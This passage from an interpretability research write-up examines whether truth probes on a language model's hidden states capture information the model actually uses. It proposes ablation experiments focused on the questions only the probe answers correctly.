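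The same problem can arise with any probe whose weights include a component the model relies on. A probe that predicts truth better overall is more likely to include such a component, so we should expect steering with it to succeed even if its extra accuracy comes from other components.

This separation is exact at the end of the model. The logit margin there is *m* = *u*·*h*, where *u* holds the model's own weights for "yes" minus those for "no". We can split the weights of a probe on the same state into two parts, *w* = *cu* + *r*, with *r* at right angles to *u*. Leaving out its constant, the probe's score is then

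*w*·*h* = *cm* + *r*·*h*

If *c* is positive, the first term ranks statements exactly as the margin does, so any advantage the probe has in ranking must come from *r*·*h*. But moving *h* along *r* doesn't change the margin, because *u*·*r* = 0. So at this point in the model, the part of the score that makes the probe better than the margin has no effect on the yes-or-no answer. The same information could have influenced the answer in earlier layers, where later processing can transform it, so we have to examine those layers experimentally.

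### Testing the questions that only the probe gets right

A more decisive experiment would focus on the questions that account for the probe's extra accuracy. Researchers would fit the probe and a cutoff for the logit margin on one set of questions. From a second set, they would select the questions that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong even with the fitted cutoff. This would exclude errors that come only from using a poor cutoff to read the model's answers.

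They would then remove what the probe reads instead of adding to it. At the layer and token where the probe works, they would replace the hidden state's component along the probe's weights with its average over all the questions, so the probe could no longer tell the statements apart. This is a gentler change than adding a large amount to that component, which may create a signal that wasn't there before.

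Suppose the model wrongly accepts a false statement, favouring "yes" over "no" by a margin of 1.5. Suppose also that removing the component the probe reads raises the margin to 2.1, while removing random components of the same size changes it by about 0.1. Then the component had been shifting the answer towards "no" by roughly 0.6, so the model was using it, but other influences were stronger. If removing the component hardly changes the margin, this answer probably didn't depend on what the probe read.

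It would be useful to compare this with the same removal on questions that both the model and the probe get right. If the removal weakened the model's correct answers there but had no effect on its answers to questions that only the probe gets right, the model would be relying on the direction in general, but not on whatever lets the probe get the extra questions right. The example with two numbers describes this situation, which ordinary steering experiments can't detect.

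To find out whether the state guides other outputs or forms too late, the researchers would also let the model continue after its answer and give it tasks that depend on the fact. Suppose a model names BMW as the maker of the B58 but still directs customers to Volvo for parts, and stops doing so when the component is removed. The model was then relying on the right information in that task. An auditor would have good reason to treat the probe's verdict as the model's belief, but could already have discovered that belief from the directions the model gave customers.

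A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information at other tokens or in other layers. Following Harding, the researchers should train several probes, remove what each one reads, and check that other properties, such as how plausible a statement sounds, stay the same. They could also try the method on falsehoods implanted through training, which the model has been shown to act on. If removing what a probe reads didn't weaken the model's commitment even to those, the method would be missing states that the model uses.
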